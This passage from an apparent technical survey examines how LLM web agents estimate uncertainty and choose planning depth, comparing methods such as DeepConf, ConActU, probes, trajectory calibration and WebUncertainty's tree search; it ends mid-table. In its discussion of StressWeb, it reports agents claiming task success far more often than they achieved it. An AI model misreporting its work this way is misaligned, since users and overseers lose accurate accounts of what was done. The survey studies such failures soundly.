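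Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the action. An agent may split its probability between typing "flights to Lisbon" and "Lisbon flights", which are the same search. Its token probabilities will fall, but its votes will stay unanimous once equivalent actions are merged. Some providers of closed models also don't return token probabilities.

Zeng and colleagues also found reason for caution when they tested perplexity with three models, using fixed rules to label each step as right or wrong. On Mind2Web, a collection of recorded website tasks, perplexity had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Actions with more predictable wording were less likely to be right. On recorded phone-app tasks, the relationship was reversed, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.75. A developer who moves an agent from one kind of task to another therefore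 can't assume that low perplexity will still mean the same thing.

Lee and colleagues tried DeepConf, a more elaborate way of using token probabilities that was designed for reasoning problems with a single answer. It drops the candidates whose tokens were least certain and gives the more certain ones more weight in the vote. The table compares its best-performing variant with a plain majority vote, both with ten samples per step.

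| Tasks | Majority vote | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | 43.2% | 43.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| GoBrowse | 88.0% | 89.1% |

The difference on WebArena-Lite is one task in 165. On Online-Mind2Web, DeepConf scored highest with only three samples, and its 24.7% was slightly above the 22.6% of an agent that took one sample. Each of those figures comes from a single run through the tasks. DeepConf's best result was 90.3% on GoBrowse with twenty samples, compared with 87.8% for majority voting. Lee and colleagues suggest that token probabilities work better on short, easy tasks.

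CATTS did better than DeepConf on WebArena-Lite and Online-Mind2Web, with 47.9% and 32.0% at its best settings. Some of that lead may come from an extra model call rather than from votes being a better signal than token probabilities. CATTS calls the model again to choose among the candidates at disputed steps, and DeepConf doesn't. Making that call at every step, with no measure of uncertainty, gave 27.4% on Online-Mind2Web. The paper doesn't test a version in which low token probabilities trigger the same call, which would be a fairer comparison of the two signals.

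### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *BrowseConf* (2025), which studies agents that search the web for answers, chose stated confidence over token entropy because it needs only a short addition to the instructions, works with any model, and refers directly to whether the task will succeed. However, the model generates this number as it does any other text, so it may not reflect the model's actual uncertainty.

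The worry seems justified for single web actions. Zeng and colleagues had a model rate each proposed action before the agent carried it out. The table shows the AUROC with GPT-5.4 as the rating model. "P(True)" is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the action is right.

| Method | Recorded websites | Live websites | Phone apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
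| Stated confidence after written reasoning | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence with records of past runs | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

On websites, the plain number did no better than chance, and reasoning first helped somewhat. The labels may partly explain the poor results, since fixed rules can mark a valid alternative as wrong, but that wouldn't explain why the last method did so much better under the same labels.

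That method is the experience bank in the paper's title. After each run, a language model labels every step as productive or unproductive. The system stores each step with its label and the confidence the model gave at the time. When a new action comes up, the system retrieves the most similar steps of both kinds and puts them in the prompt. The model can then see, for example, that it gave 90% confidence to a similar click that proved unproductive. The method doesn't require retraining the model, and the bank starts empty. The benefit presumably depends on new tasks resembling old ones, so the method should suit an agent that works on the same few sites every day.

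Stated confidence is much better at judging a finished answer. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models hard research questions from three collections, mostly requiring long web searches, and had them state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 and beat every token-probability measure in all 15 combinations of model and question set. For two of the models, they also ran each question eight times and measured how much the runs agreed. The best agreement measure was usually worse than the confidence stated in a single run, even though it required eight runs.

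Halfway through a run, though, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at the 90% mark all were still below 0.70. These agents often drop one line of search and start another, so confidence in the current line is weak evidence about the final answer. Lin and colleagues also found that, in runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. An agent's statement at step eight that it is "70% sure" is therefore not a reliable forecast of how the run will end.

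It's also unclear how far the 0.85 applies to agents that change things. A research agent can check its answer against the evidence it has collected, while an agent that submits a form may have only a misleading "Saved" message to rely on.

### ConActU: two kinds of doubt from one set of scores

A single confidence score doesn't reveal whether the agent knows too little or has several good options. Zhang and colleagues try to separate the two in WebUncertainty. Their agent proposes K candidate actions and gives each a confidence score c between 0 and 1. A measure called ConActU then computes:

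- p = c / Σc for each candidate, so that the rescaled scores add up to 1.
- E = (1/K) Σ c, the mean confidence.
- H = −(1/ln K) Σ p ln p, the entropy of the rescaled scores divided by its maximum, so that it runs from 0 to 1.
- EU = 1 − E, their epistemic uncertainty.
- AU = H × E, their aleatoric uncertainty.

Low scores for every action are meant to indicate that the agent lacks knowledge, and several high scores that it faces a real choice. If the agent gives the 11:15, 14:30 and 19:05 departures 0.9 each, EU is 0.10 and AU is 0.90. These values indicate a real choice, as intended, but the agent can't tell from them whether the user could settle it.

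Other scores give stranger results.

| Scores for three candidates | What the agent seems to think | EU | AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | All three are good | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | One is clearly right | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | None looks right | 0.70 | 0.30 |

EU is almost as high for an agent with one clear choice as for an agent with none, because it depends on the average score. Every bad option that the agent correctly rejects lowers E, and listing more bad options lowers it further. With one score of 0.9 and four of 0.1, EU is 0.74, which is higher than for an agent that gives every option 0.3.

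If the model's scores for the candidates add up to 1, their mean E is always 1/K. EU is then always 0.67 with three candidates, however uncertain the agent is. Taking one minus the highest score instead of one minus the mean would at least separate the last two rows of the table (0.1 against 0.7), though that is also untested.

A second problem is that AU and EU can't both be above one half. H is at most 1, so AU is at most E, and AU + EU is at most E + (1 − E) = 1. But WebUncertainty's tree search, which tries out actions before committing, sorts failed actions by whether EU and AU are "high" or "low", and penalizes most harshly those where both are high. The paper gives no cut-offs for "high" and "low". If both cut-offs are 0.5, the harshest penalty never applies, and an action from the second row of the table counts as a hallucination because its EU is high and its AU is low. Lower cut-offs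 would allow all four combinations, but it would then be hard to say what they mean.

WebUncertainty may still work well as an agent, and it did complete fewer tasks when Zhang and colleagues removed ConActU. But that comparison evaluates the search as a whole, and they don't report whether EU or AU predicts errors. They also acknowledge that the method depends on how well calibrated the underlying model is, which is a concern because plain stated confidence did poorly on web actions in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

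### Confidence in where to click

An agent that works from screenshots can choose the right button and still click in the wrong place. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models' confidence matched their accuracy in locating targets. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution screenshots from professional software with small targets, three models of about seven billion parameters were badly overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.481, 0.589 and 0.631.

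Their remedy, HyperClick, trains a model to output a position and a confidence together. Training rewards the right format, a click inside the correct element's box, and a confidence close to a target value. That target is 1 at the centre of the box, falls along a bell curve towards the edges, and is 0 outside. With their settings, the target confidence is 0.61 for a click a quarter of the box's width from the centre, and 0.14 for a click at the middle of a side edge.

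Although a click just inside that edge still works, Zhang, Fu and colleagues want confidence to rank clicks by quality and help an agent hold back the doubtful ones. They say it is not meant to be the probability of a hit.

HyperClick's seven-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 0.249. Some of that improvement comes from higher accuracy, since HyperClick hit 48.2% of the targets and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on, hit 26.8%. When a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which puts Qwen's average confidence at about 0.90. At that confidence, the higher accuracy alone would have lowered the ECE to about 0.42. The rest of the drop, to 0.249, comes from confidence scores that match accuracy more closely, though the average gap between the two is still large at 25 points.

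The confidence reward also needs to be combined with the other rewards. When Zhang, Fu and colleagues used it alone, accuracy on an easier benchmark fell to 2.1% because the model learned to click in the wrong place and state a confidence of 0, which earns the full reward. Adding it to the other two rewards did not reduce accuracy, which was 93.7% with all three and 92.3% without the confidence reward.

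*SafeGround* (2026) gets a similar signal without training by applying the voting idea to clicks. It samples the model's click many times, divides the screen into a grid and finds the regions where the clicks cluster. The position is uncertain if two regions are nearly tied or the clicks scatter across the whole screen. These measures are similar to the margin and the entropy for actions. The method needs only the model's outputs, but each extra sample adds computation.

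Both methods start from an instruction that already names the target, so neither can help an agent that has chosen the wrong row. Zhang, Fu and colleagues didn't extend their training to planning, and they consider reliable planning even more important for finishing a task.

### Probes of internal activity

While a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. A probe is a small statistical model trained to make predictions from those numbers. It might detect signs of trouble that don't appear in the output.

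Mammen and colleagues tested this on coding agents. Their better probe records the model's last-layer activations at the end of each action and averages them over the run. It compresses the average to 64 numbers, which a logistic regression turns into a probability of success. They compared the probe with two scores built from token probabilities, one using the average probability and the other using 48 features of how the probabilities change over the run.

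The agents used three open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters and worked on Bash, SQL and Python tasks of at most ten turns. AUROC ranges over the nine combinations were:

| Signal | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Pattern of token probabilities | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Probe of actions | 0.65 | 0.84 |

The probe beat both token-based scores in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, DeepSeek on Bash, it lost to the pattern score, but a second probe, which tracks how the internal activity shifts from step to step, beat both token-based scores. The internal activity therefore seems to hold information that the token probabilities don't. However, the probes were not better calibrated overall, since one of the token-based scores had the lowest ECE in six of the nine combinations.

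The evidence for web agents is indirect, because none of the tasks involved reading a web page. Mammen and colleagues also didn't compare the probes with stated confidence or with votes. They trained and tested each probe on the same kind of task, so we don't yet know whether a probe trained on one website would work on another. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes the numbers it uses, and in principle it could give a warning before each action. But the probe that did best averages over all the actions in a run, so its results show how well it judges finished runs. They don't show whether it could warn an agent about to press the wrong "Change" button.

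## Judging the whole task and choosing how far ahead to plan

An agent can be confident in its next click but still very uncertain whether it will complete the task. This task-level uncertainty affects how far ahead the agent should plan, because a ten-step plan for an unfamiliar site may include steps the site doesn't support.

### Planning everything first, or one subgoal at a time

In explicit planning, the agent writes down the subgoals for the whole task and then carries them out. In implicit planning, it chooses only the next subgoal, acts, and looks at the page again. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) defines the terms similarly, and counts a plan as explicit even if the agent revises it along the way.

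Zhang and colleagues show how explicit and implicit planners can each fail when an agent has to find a highly rated 2024 book on Amazon. The explicit planner plans in advance to use a "Publication Year" filter, but the sidebar has no such filter, so the run fails. The implicit planner picks the best-rated book on the current page without sorting all the results by rating.

The second kind of failure becomes more likely in long tasks. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, describe "context drift", in which recent pages and instructions gradually displace the original goal. A written plan helps the agent keep track of the goal, but once a page differs from what was planned for, the agent has to replan or fail. In Shahnovsky and Dror's comparison on WebArena, the step-by-step agent completed 38.41% of tasks and took paths closer to human ones. The agent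 with a full plan did better on technical measures such as picking the right page element (89%).

An agent can also write a full plan and rewrite it at every step. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) compared this with writing a plan once, using 158 hard WebArena tasks. An agent without a planning module had failed each of these tasks in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. The planning agents had five attempts per task.

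| Model | Plan | Tasks solved at least once | Success rate on those tasks | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Rewritten | 5.1% | 42% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Written once | 5.1% | 42% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Rewritten | 5.1% | 55% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Written once | 2.5% | 85% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rewritten | 9.5% | 39% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Written once | 5.7% | 53% | 3.0% |

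The last column is the product of the two before it. With a fixed plan, Qwen and Gemini were more consistent on the tasks they could solve, but they could solve fewer tasks and did slightly worse overall. The agents that rewrote their plans often went in circles, lost track of their progress or ticked off subgoals too early. The numbers are small, since 2.5% of 158 tasks is only four. The fixed-plan agents also used separate model calls for planning and acting, so rewriting wasn't the only difference.

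All the plans in the table are numbered lists of subgoals. When Gemini wrote its fixed plan as a short narrative instead, its overall success rate was about 5.5%, higher than with either kind of list.

### How WebUncertainty switches between the two

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes agents that begin with a global plan and switch to planning one step at a time when something fails. WebUncertainty tries to choose the right mode before anything fails. Its rule works as follows:

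1. An analysis model reads the user's instruction, the current page and the history of the run.
2. It outputs the goals that remain and a score u between 0 and 1. A high score is meant to indicate an unfamiliar page and complex work still to do.
3. If u is at or below a threshold δ, a planning model writes out all the remaining subgoals and passes on the first one.
4. If u is above δ, the planning model names only the next subgoal.
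5. The agent works on that subgoal, and the cycle then starts again.

Suppose δ is 0.4, the value that worked best in the paper, and the agent is looking at the user's list of trips. The analysis model gives a score of 0.2, so the planner writes "open the Lisbon trip, press Change, choose a later departure, confirm" and passes along the first subgoal, "open the Lisbon trip". The next page has an unexpected notice that some fares have special conditions. The score rises to 0.7, so the planner writes only one subgoal, "read the conditions".

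Under this rule, the agent commits to one subgoal at a time, even in explicit mode. The two modes differ only in whether the model writes out the later subgoals before choosing the first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explicit planning did worse on live websites because rigid plans go out of date. But the agent uses only the first subgoal of each plan, so the plan has little time to go out of date.

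The score also combines complexity and unpredictability, which don't always occur together. A long task on a familiar site is complex but predictable, and a full plan probably helps most with this kind of task. It is unclear from the description of u whether such a task should score high or low.

To test the switch, the researchers ran the system in each mode alone and then with switching, using Qwen-Max, a model from January 2025.

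| Planning mode | WebArena (812 tasks) | WebVoyager (129 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Always explicit | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Always implicit | 38.2% | 58.1% |
| Adaptive | 40.1% | 63.6% |

Adaptive planning did best on both benchmarks, but the margins are small. It completed about eight more tasks than the better fixed mode on WebArena, and seven more on WebVoyager. The researchers also varied the threshold on WebVoyager:

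| Threshold δ | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 58.1% | 59.7% | 63.6% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 56.6% |

At a threshold of 0 the agent almost always plans implicitly, and at 1 it always plans explicitly, so these two settings match the fixed modes. Results rise and fall fairly smoothly between them, which is some evidence that the gain isn't due to chance. However, 63.6% is the best of six settings on the same 129 tasks, so it probably overstates how well the switch would do on new ones. The 0.9-point gain on WebArena may be a better guide to how much the switch would help there.

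Zhang and colleagues never check the score against real outcomes, which is the main gap in the evidence. They don't report whether tasks scored 0.8 fail more often than tasks scored 0.2, or whether explicit planning works better when the score is low. They also don't compare their rule with random switching at the same rate, which would show how much of the gain depends on the score.

### Can agents forecast their own success?

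WebUncertainty's score is a model's judgement of how hard its own task will be. The closest direct test of such judgements comes from programming. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually span several files. For each of three models, one copy did the task and another estimated the chance of success.

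Before the task, the estimating copy could read the code but not run or change it. After the task, it reviewed the proposed change, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to look for bugs first. The table gives the average estimate for each condition, with the AUROC in brackets (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Ordinary review after | Bug hunt after |
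|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every estimate was far too high. Forecasts made before the task were slightly better than ordinary reviews at distinguishing successes from failures, even though the forecaster had less information. This held for all three models, but with 100 tasks the differences aren't statistically significant.

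Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success because the setting's exact internal name was uncertain. After being shown a tidy piece of code, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the code failed.

Looking for bugs lowered the models' estimates, but lower estimates don't always reflect better judgement. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about 11 points for working code and 12 for faulty code. A developer could get a larger benefit by rescaling the estimates from ordinary reviews to fit known outcomes. The other two models lowered their estimates more for faulty code than for working code, though this difference could be due to chance.

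The same approach to planning would work poorly with forecasts like these. If u were one minus Gemini's forecast, it would average 0.01, and the agent would write a full plan for nearly every task. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much, because Gemini's forecasts ranked the tasks little better than chance.

There is evidence that web agents are overconfident at the end of a task. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten constructed websites. Even on the unaltered sites, agents claimed success more often than they achieved it. When the researchers changed the rules, for example by requiring a double click instead of the usual single click, claimed successes reached 5.3 times the real number. The agents were reporting completion, not forecasting it, and all the models in both studies now have successors.

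### Doubt halfway through

An agent could also revise its forecast as it works, and change its plan when its confidence drops. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% when a run was a quarter done to 17% when it was three quarters done. But it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so an agent that gave up when its confidence dropped would have abandoned many runs that would have succeeded.

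Web research agents had the opposite problem. Li and colleagues found that halfway through their runs, the agents stated an average confidence of 77%, but their success rate was 31%. A rule that flagged every run with confidence below 90% at that point would catch 96% of the failures. However, 64% of the flagged runs would fail, barely more than the 62% failure rate across all runs. The same rule applied at the end of each run would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged would be failures.

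Part of the reason is that these agents often drop one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs included at least one detectable change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run.

Stated confidence was more useful on command-line tasks, with a halfway AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, so early mistakes are harder to recover from. If so, confidence might also be more informative halfway through a booking than halfway through a search, but they didn't test agents that fill in forms or change records. Kaddour and colleagues found lower halfway AUROCs for coding, from 0.51 to 0.64, but they used different tasks and models, and a separate copy of the model gave the estimates.

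### Fitting confidence to past outcomes

A developer with records of past runs can learn which signs go with failure. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) present in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, does this with token probabilities from the whole run. It turns them into 48 numbers, or features, which describe:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next;
- how much it varies within a step;
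- what it looks like at the first and last steps;
- how long the run and its steps are.

A logistic regression then gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability of success. One version sets many of the weights to zero, which helps prevent overfitting with only a few hundred runs to learn from. The table compares this version with stated confidence on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

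| Questions | Stated confidence: ECE | Trajectory calibration: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Trajectory calibration: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

AUROC hardly improved on HLE, even though that result looks the most impressive. The method mostly learned that the agent rarely succeeds on these questions, and lowered its confidence on all of them. On the other two datasets, it also became better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones.

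The learned weights don't always transfer to other kinds of task. Weights from SimpleQA worked well on another set of factual questions, but on GPQA they gave an ECE of 0.304, three times the ECE of weights fitted to GPQA. The researchers also trained a general version on seven question sets and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark that requires planning and tool use. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a version trained on GAIA, but its AUROC was slightly lower (0.647 against 0.686).

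None of these benchmarks involves operating a website. Mammen and colleagues tested this method on coding agents, as the score based on the pattern of token probabilities, and it usually did worse than their probe of internal activity. The method also uses features from a finished run, so these results don't show that it could help an agent choose a plan at the start.

Training can instead teach the agent to give better forecasts as it works. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* rewards the confidence c that the agent states at each step according to how the run ends:

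reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the true chance of success is 30%. An agent that always forecasts 90% scores 0.99 when it succeeds and 0.19 when it fails, for an average of 0.43. Forecasting 30% gives an average of 0.79, the highest possible. The agent therefore gets the best average score by reporting its true chance of success, provided it can estimate that chance accurately.

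The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, training lowered the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this drop came from a fall in average confidence, from 48% to between 8% and 16%. But the forecasts also got better at ranking successes above failures. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The success rate didn't fall.

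The agent got better at predicting which ALFWorld tasks it would fail, but not at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. This improvement could still be useful for choosing a planning mode, because it appeared at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback. In a second text game, the agent showed some sign of getting better at telling attempts apart, but only early in the run.

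The most relevant test for web agents was WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the results were inconclusive. On recorded runs, training raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.85, but the test data contained only about 20 successful steps. In live runs, the agent succeeded 0.9% of the time before training and 1.6% after. Only two or three test tasks had both a successful and a failed attempt, far too few to tell whether the agent could distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

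### Trying again when the finished answer looks doubtful

An agent's confidence is most informative once it has an answer, which is when *BrowseConf* uses it. The agent researches a question, gives an answer and states its confidence from 0 to 100. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the agent starts again, for up to ten attempts in total. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the system returns the answer with the highest confidence.

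The researchers use a separate set of questions to choose the threshold. They take the lowest value at which the answers scoring above it are more accurate than average by at least a chosen percentage. If the agent is right 30% of the time overall and the chosen percentage is 10%, the answers above the threshold must be right at least 33% of the time.

This works even though the agents are badly overconfident. On BrowseComp, the better of the two models was right only 53% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90 to 94. But answers with a confidence below 70 were almost never right, and those above 95 were right more than twice as often as average. This ranking is enough because the system sets its threshold from results instead of treating the stated confidence as the actual chance of being right.

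*BrowseConf* compares three ways of starting again with voting among ten complete attempts:

| Method on BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b: correct | Average attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1: correct | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Majority vote | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2% | 10 | 38.7% | 10 |
| Restart from scratch | 52.1% | 3.76 | 41.3% | 5.67 |
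| Restart with a summary of earlier attempts | 48.7% | 3.31 | 40.1% | 5.55 |
| Restart, avoiding earlier answers | 54.5% | 3.87 | 41.8% | 5.72 |

The last method did best here, with roughly half the attempts or fewer. Its risk is that the agent may give a correct answer with low confidence and then have to avoid that answer. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, DeepSeek got 54.3% with this method, 59.2% when it restarted from scratch, and 59.9% with a majority vote. Restarting used much less computation than the majority vote but wasn't more accurate.

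Li and colleagues compared restarting after a doubtful answer, while avoiding earlier answers, with making the agent stop and reflect during the run whenever its confidence fell below 80%. Restarting was more accurate for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three sets of questions.

All of these agents only search and read, so a failed attempt has no lasting effect. If an agent has already paid for the 11:15 flight, starting again could mean paying for a second change. An agent could still use the method for steps that change nothing, such as finding the cheapest evening departure, and repeat that search until it is confident enough to book.

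## Searching among actions when a step is uncertain

An agent that can't decide between the airline's two "Change" buttons can compare them more carefully before pressing either, or it can press one, look at the page that appears, and go back if it was the wrong one. Researchers call the second approach tree search, because each action leads to another page and the pages the agent could reach branch out like a tree. Comparing actions takes only computation, while trying them gives the agent real information about the site but can also change things on it.

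### From best-first search to WebPilot

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, were the first to show that tree search helps agents on realistic websites. Their agent searches as follows:

1. It samples 20 suggestions for the next action and keeps the five most common.
2. It tries each of the five on the site and adds the resulting pages to a list.
3. It takes the most promising page from the list and has GPT-4o judge it 20 times. Each judgement is worth 1 for a finished task, 0.5 for a page on the way there and 0 for a failure, and the average is the page's score.
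4. It repeats the process from that page until a page scores high enough or it has examined 20 pages. It then returns to the best page it found and carries on from there.

This is best-first search, since the agent always continues from the page that looks best so far. It raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks that involve images.

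The gain from search depended heavily on how well the model judged pages. On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search, 28.5% with one judgement per page and 37.0% with twenty. When Koh and colleagues replaced the model's judgements with the benchmark's record of whether the task was complete, the rate reached 43.5%. An agent can therefore find the right page and still leave it because the model scored it too low.

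Search was also slow, requiring up to 20 times as many model calls. To return to an earlier page, the software reset the whole site and repeated every action that had led there, because the browser's "back" button can lose the scroll position and any typed text.

*Agent Q* (2024) applied a different algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, to web pages. *WebPilot* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined that algorithm with a plan that splits the task into subtasks. It searches within each subtask, which keeps the trees small. For example, to invite David to a project and report his email address, it opens the project, finds the "Members" page, and then reads the address.

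After each action, WebPilot scores how well the action worked and how promising the new page looks, and averages the two. It also writes notes for its next attempt. For example, if it clicks "Settings" and finds nothing about members, it notes not to click "Settings" again. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 37.2% on WebArena, almost double that of Koh and colleagues' agent. The planning and the notes probably account for some of that improvement, so the comparison doesn't show that Monte Carlo tree search is better than best-first search.

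### Monte Carlo tree search in four phases

Monte Carlo tree search became well known through programs that play the board game Go. It spreads a limited number of attempts over many possible paths, returning mostly to those that have gone well but sometimes trying neglected ones. Each round has four phases:

1. **Selection.** The search starts at the current page and follows the tree downwards, choosing one action at each page, until it reaches the edge of what it has explored.
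2. **Expansion.** It adds new candidate actions there.
3. **Simulation.** It estimates how good the new position is. A Go program can play random moves to the end of the game and see who wins. Random clicking would rarely finish a web task, so web agents usually have a model score the page instead.
4. **Backpropagation.** It passes the score, or reward, back along the path and updates the average for every action on it.

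The standard selection rule picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average reward so far for action a on page s. N(s) is the number of visits to the page, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has chosen that action there, and c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

Suppose an agent has visited the airline's home page ten times. It chose "My trips" eight times, with an average reward of 0.6, and the search box twice, with an average of 0.5. If c is 0.5, "My trips" gets 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87 and the search box gets 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04. The agent tries the search box next, even though its average is lower, because two attempts are weak evidence.

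### How WebUncertainty searches

WebUncertainty runs this algorithm separately for each subgoal, with at most ten expansions. It uses the agent's confidence to choose which action to try and to decide what a failure means.

In the selection phase, it picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = w P(a) √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The sum counts all the choices the search has made on that page, and w is set to 5. P(a) is the prior, a guess at the action's value made before the search tries it. For the prior, Zhang and colleagues use the agent's confidence in each candidate, rescaled so that the priors add up to 1. If the agent gives the two "Change" buttons 0.9 and 0.6, their priors are 0.6 and 0.4. After the search has tried the first button once, its bonus is 5 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 1.5, while the second button's is 5 × 0.4 × 1/1 = 2.0. The bonus favours confident choices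 at first, then shifts towards untried ones.

After each action, a model scores the new page. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the search accepts the action and uses the score as its reward. Otherwise, the reward depends on ConActU's two measures of uncertainty, EU and AU. EU is high when the agent's average confidence in its candidate actions is low, and AU is high when the agent gives several of them similarly high ratings.

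| EU | AU | How Zhang and colleagues interpret the failure | Reward | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The situation is chaotic and unreliable | −5 | Keep the search away from this path |
| High | Low | The agent lacks knowledge and has hallucinated | −1 | Back up and explore a neighbouring branch |
| Low | High | The agent knows enough, but several options were plausible | The page's own score | Try another candidate from the same page |
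| Low | Low | The agent was confident and simply wrong | 0 | Generate new candidates |

The idea is sensible, since an agent that knows nothing about a page should probably leave it, while one that picked the wrong option out of several good ones should try the others. But the rewards may not always have the intended effect. Suppose the first "Change" button leads to a page that scores 4, below a threshold of 6, and that untried actions start with an average of zero. The second button then has a total of 2.0. The first button's total is its reward plus its bonus of 1.5:

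- With a reward of −5, −1 or 0, it gets −3.5, 0.5 or 1.5, so the search moves on to the second button.
- With the page's own score of 4, it gets 5.5, so the search goes back to the first button.

The last case is when the agent is supposed to try another candidate. A higher starting value for untried actions would fix this, but Zhang and colleagues don't give the value they used.

The treatment also can't distinguish between candidates on the same page, because EU and AU describe the whole set. If the agent gives one button 0.9 and two others 0.1, a failure gets the same reward whichever of the three the agent pressed.

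### WebUncertainty's results

Zhang and colleagues compared WebUncertainty with WebPilot and with AgentOccam, which removes clutter from the page and limits the available actions but doesn't use tree search. They ran every agent with two models.

| Agent | WebArena, GPT-4-Turbo | WebArena, Qwen-Max | WebVoyager, GPT-4-Turbo | WebVoyager, Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebUncertainty | 46.9% | 40.1% | 65.9% | 63.6% |
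| AgentOccam | 43.1% | 38.4% | 64.3% | 58.9% |
| WebPilot | 37.6% | 34.5% | 62.0% | 55.8% |

WebUncertainty came first in all four comparisons. It solved about 31 more of WebArena's 812 tasks than AgentOccam with GPT-4-Turbo, but only two more of the 129 WebVoyager tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison leaves out a version of AgentOccam with an added judge, which Koh and colleagues list at 45.7% on WebArena. WebUncertainty's lead over that version is about ten tasks.

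Results for the same agent can vary considerably between research groups. In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) tested AgentOccam on apparently the same 129 WebVoyager tasks, and it completed 48.8%, compared with 64.3% in the table. They probably used a different model, GPT-4o, and live sites change, but a lead of two tasks is very small compared with a 15-point gap. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that WebUncertainty completed 67.0% of WebArena's forum tasks and WebPilot only 37.7%, but WebPilot's published score on those tasks, with GPT-4o, was 65.1%.

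The ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, is better evidence that the measure of doubt matters. Removing ConActU lowered the Qwen-Max version's score by 9.3 points on WebVoyager and 3.4 on WebArena, more than any other change did. It then scored below AgentOccam on both benchmarks, so ordinary tree search wasn't enough to beat an agent that doesn't search. However, removing ConActU apparently removed both the confidence prior and the four treatments of failure, and either could explain most of the drop.

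WebUncertainty is fairly fast for a search agent. On WebVoyager with Qwen-Max, it averaged 351 seconds per task, compared with 804 for WebPilot and 307 for AgentOccam. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tokens each agent used.

The thresholds are a bigger concern. The researchers varied τ on the 129 WebVoyager tasks with Qwen-Max:

| Threshold τ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
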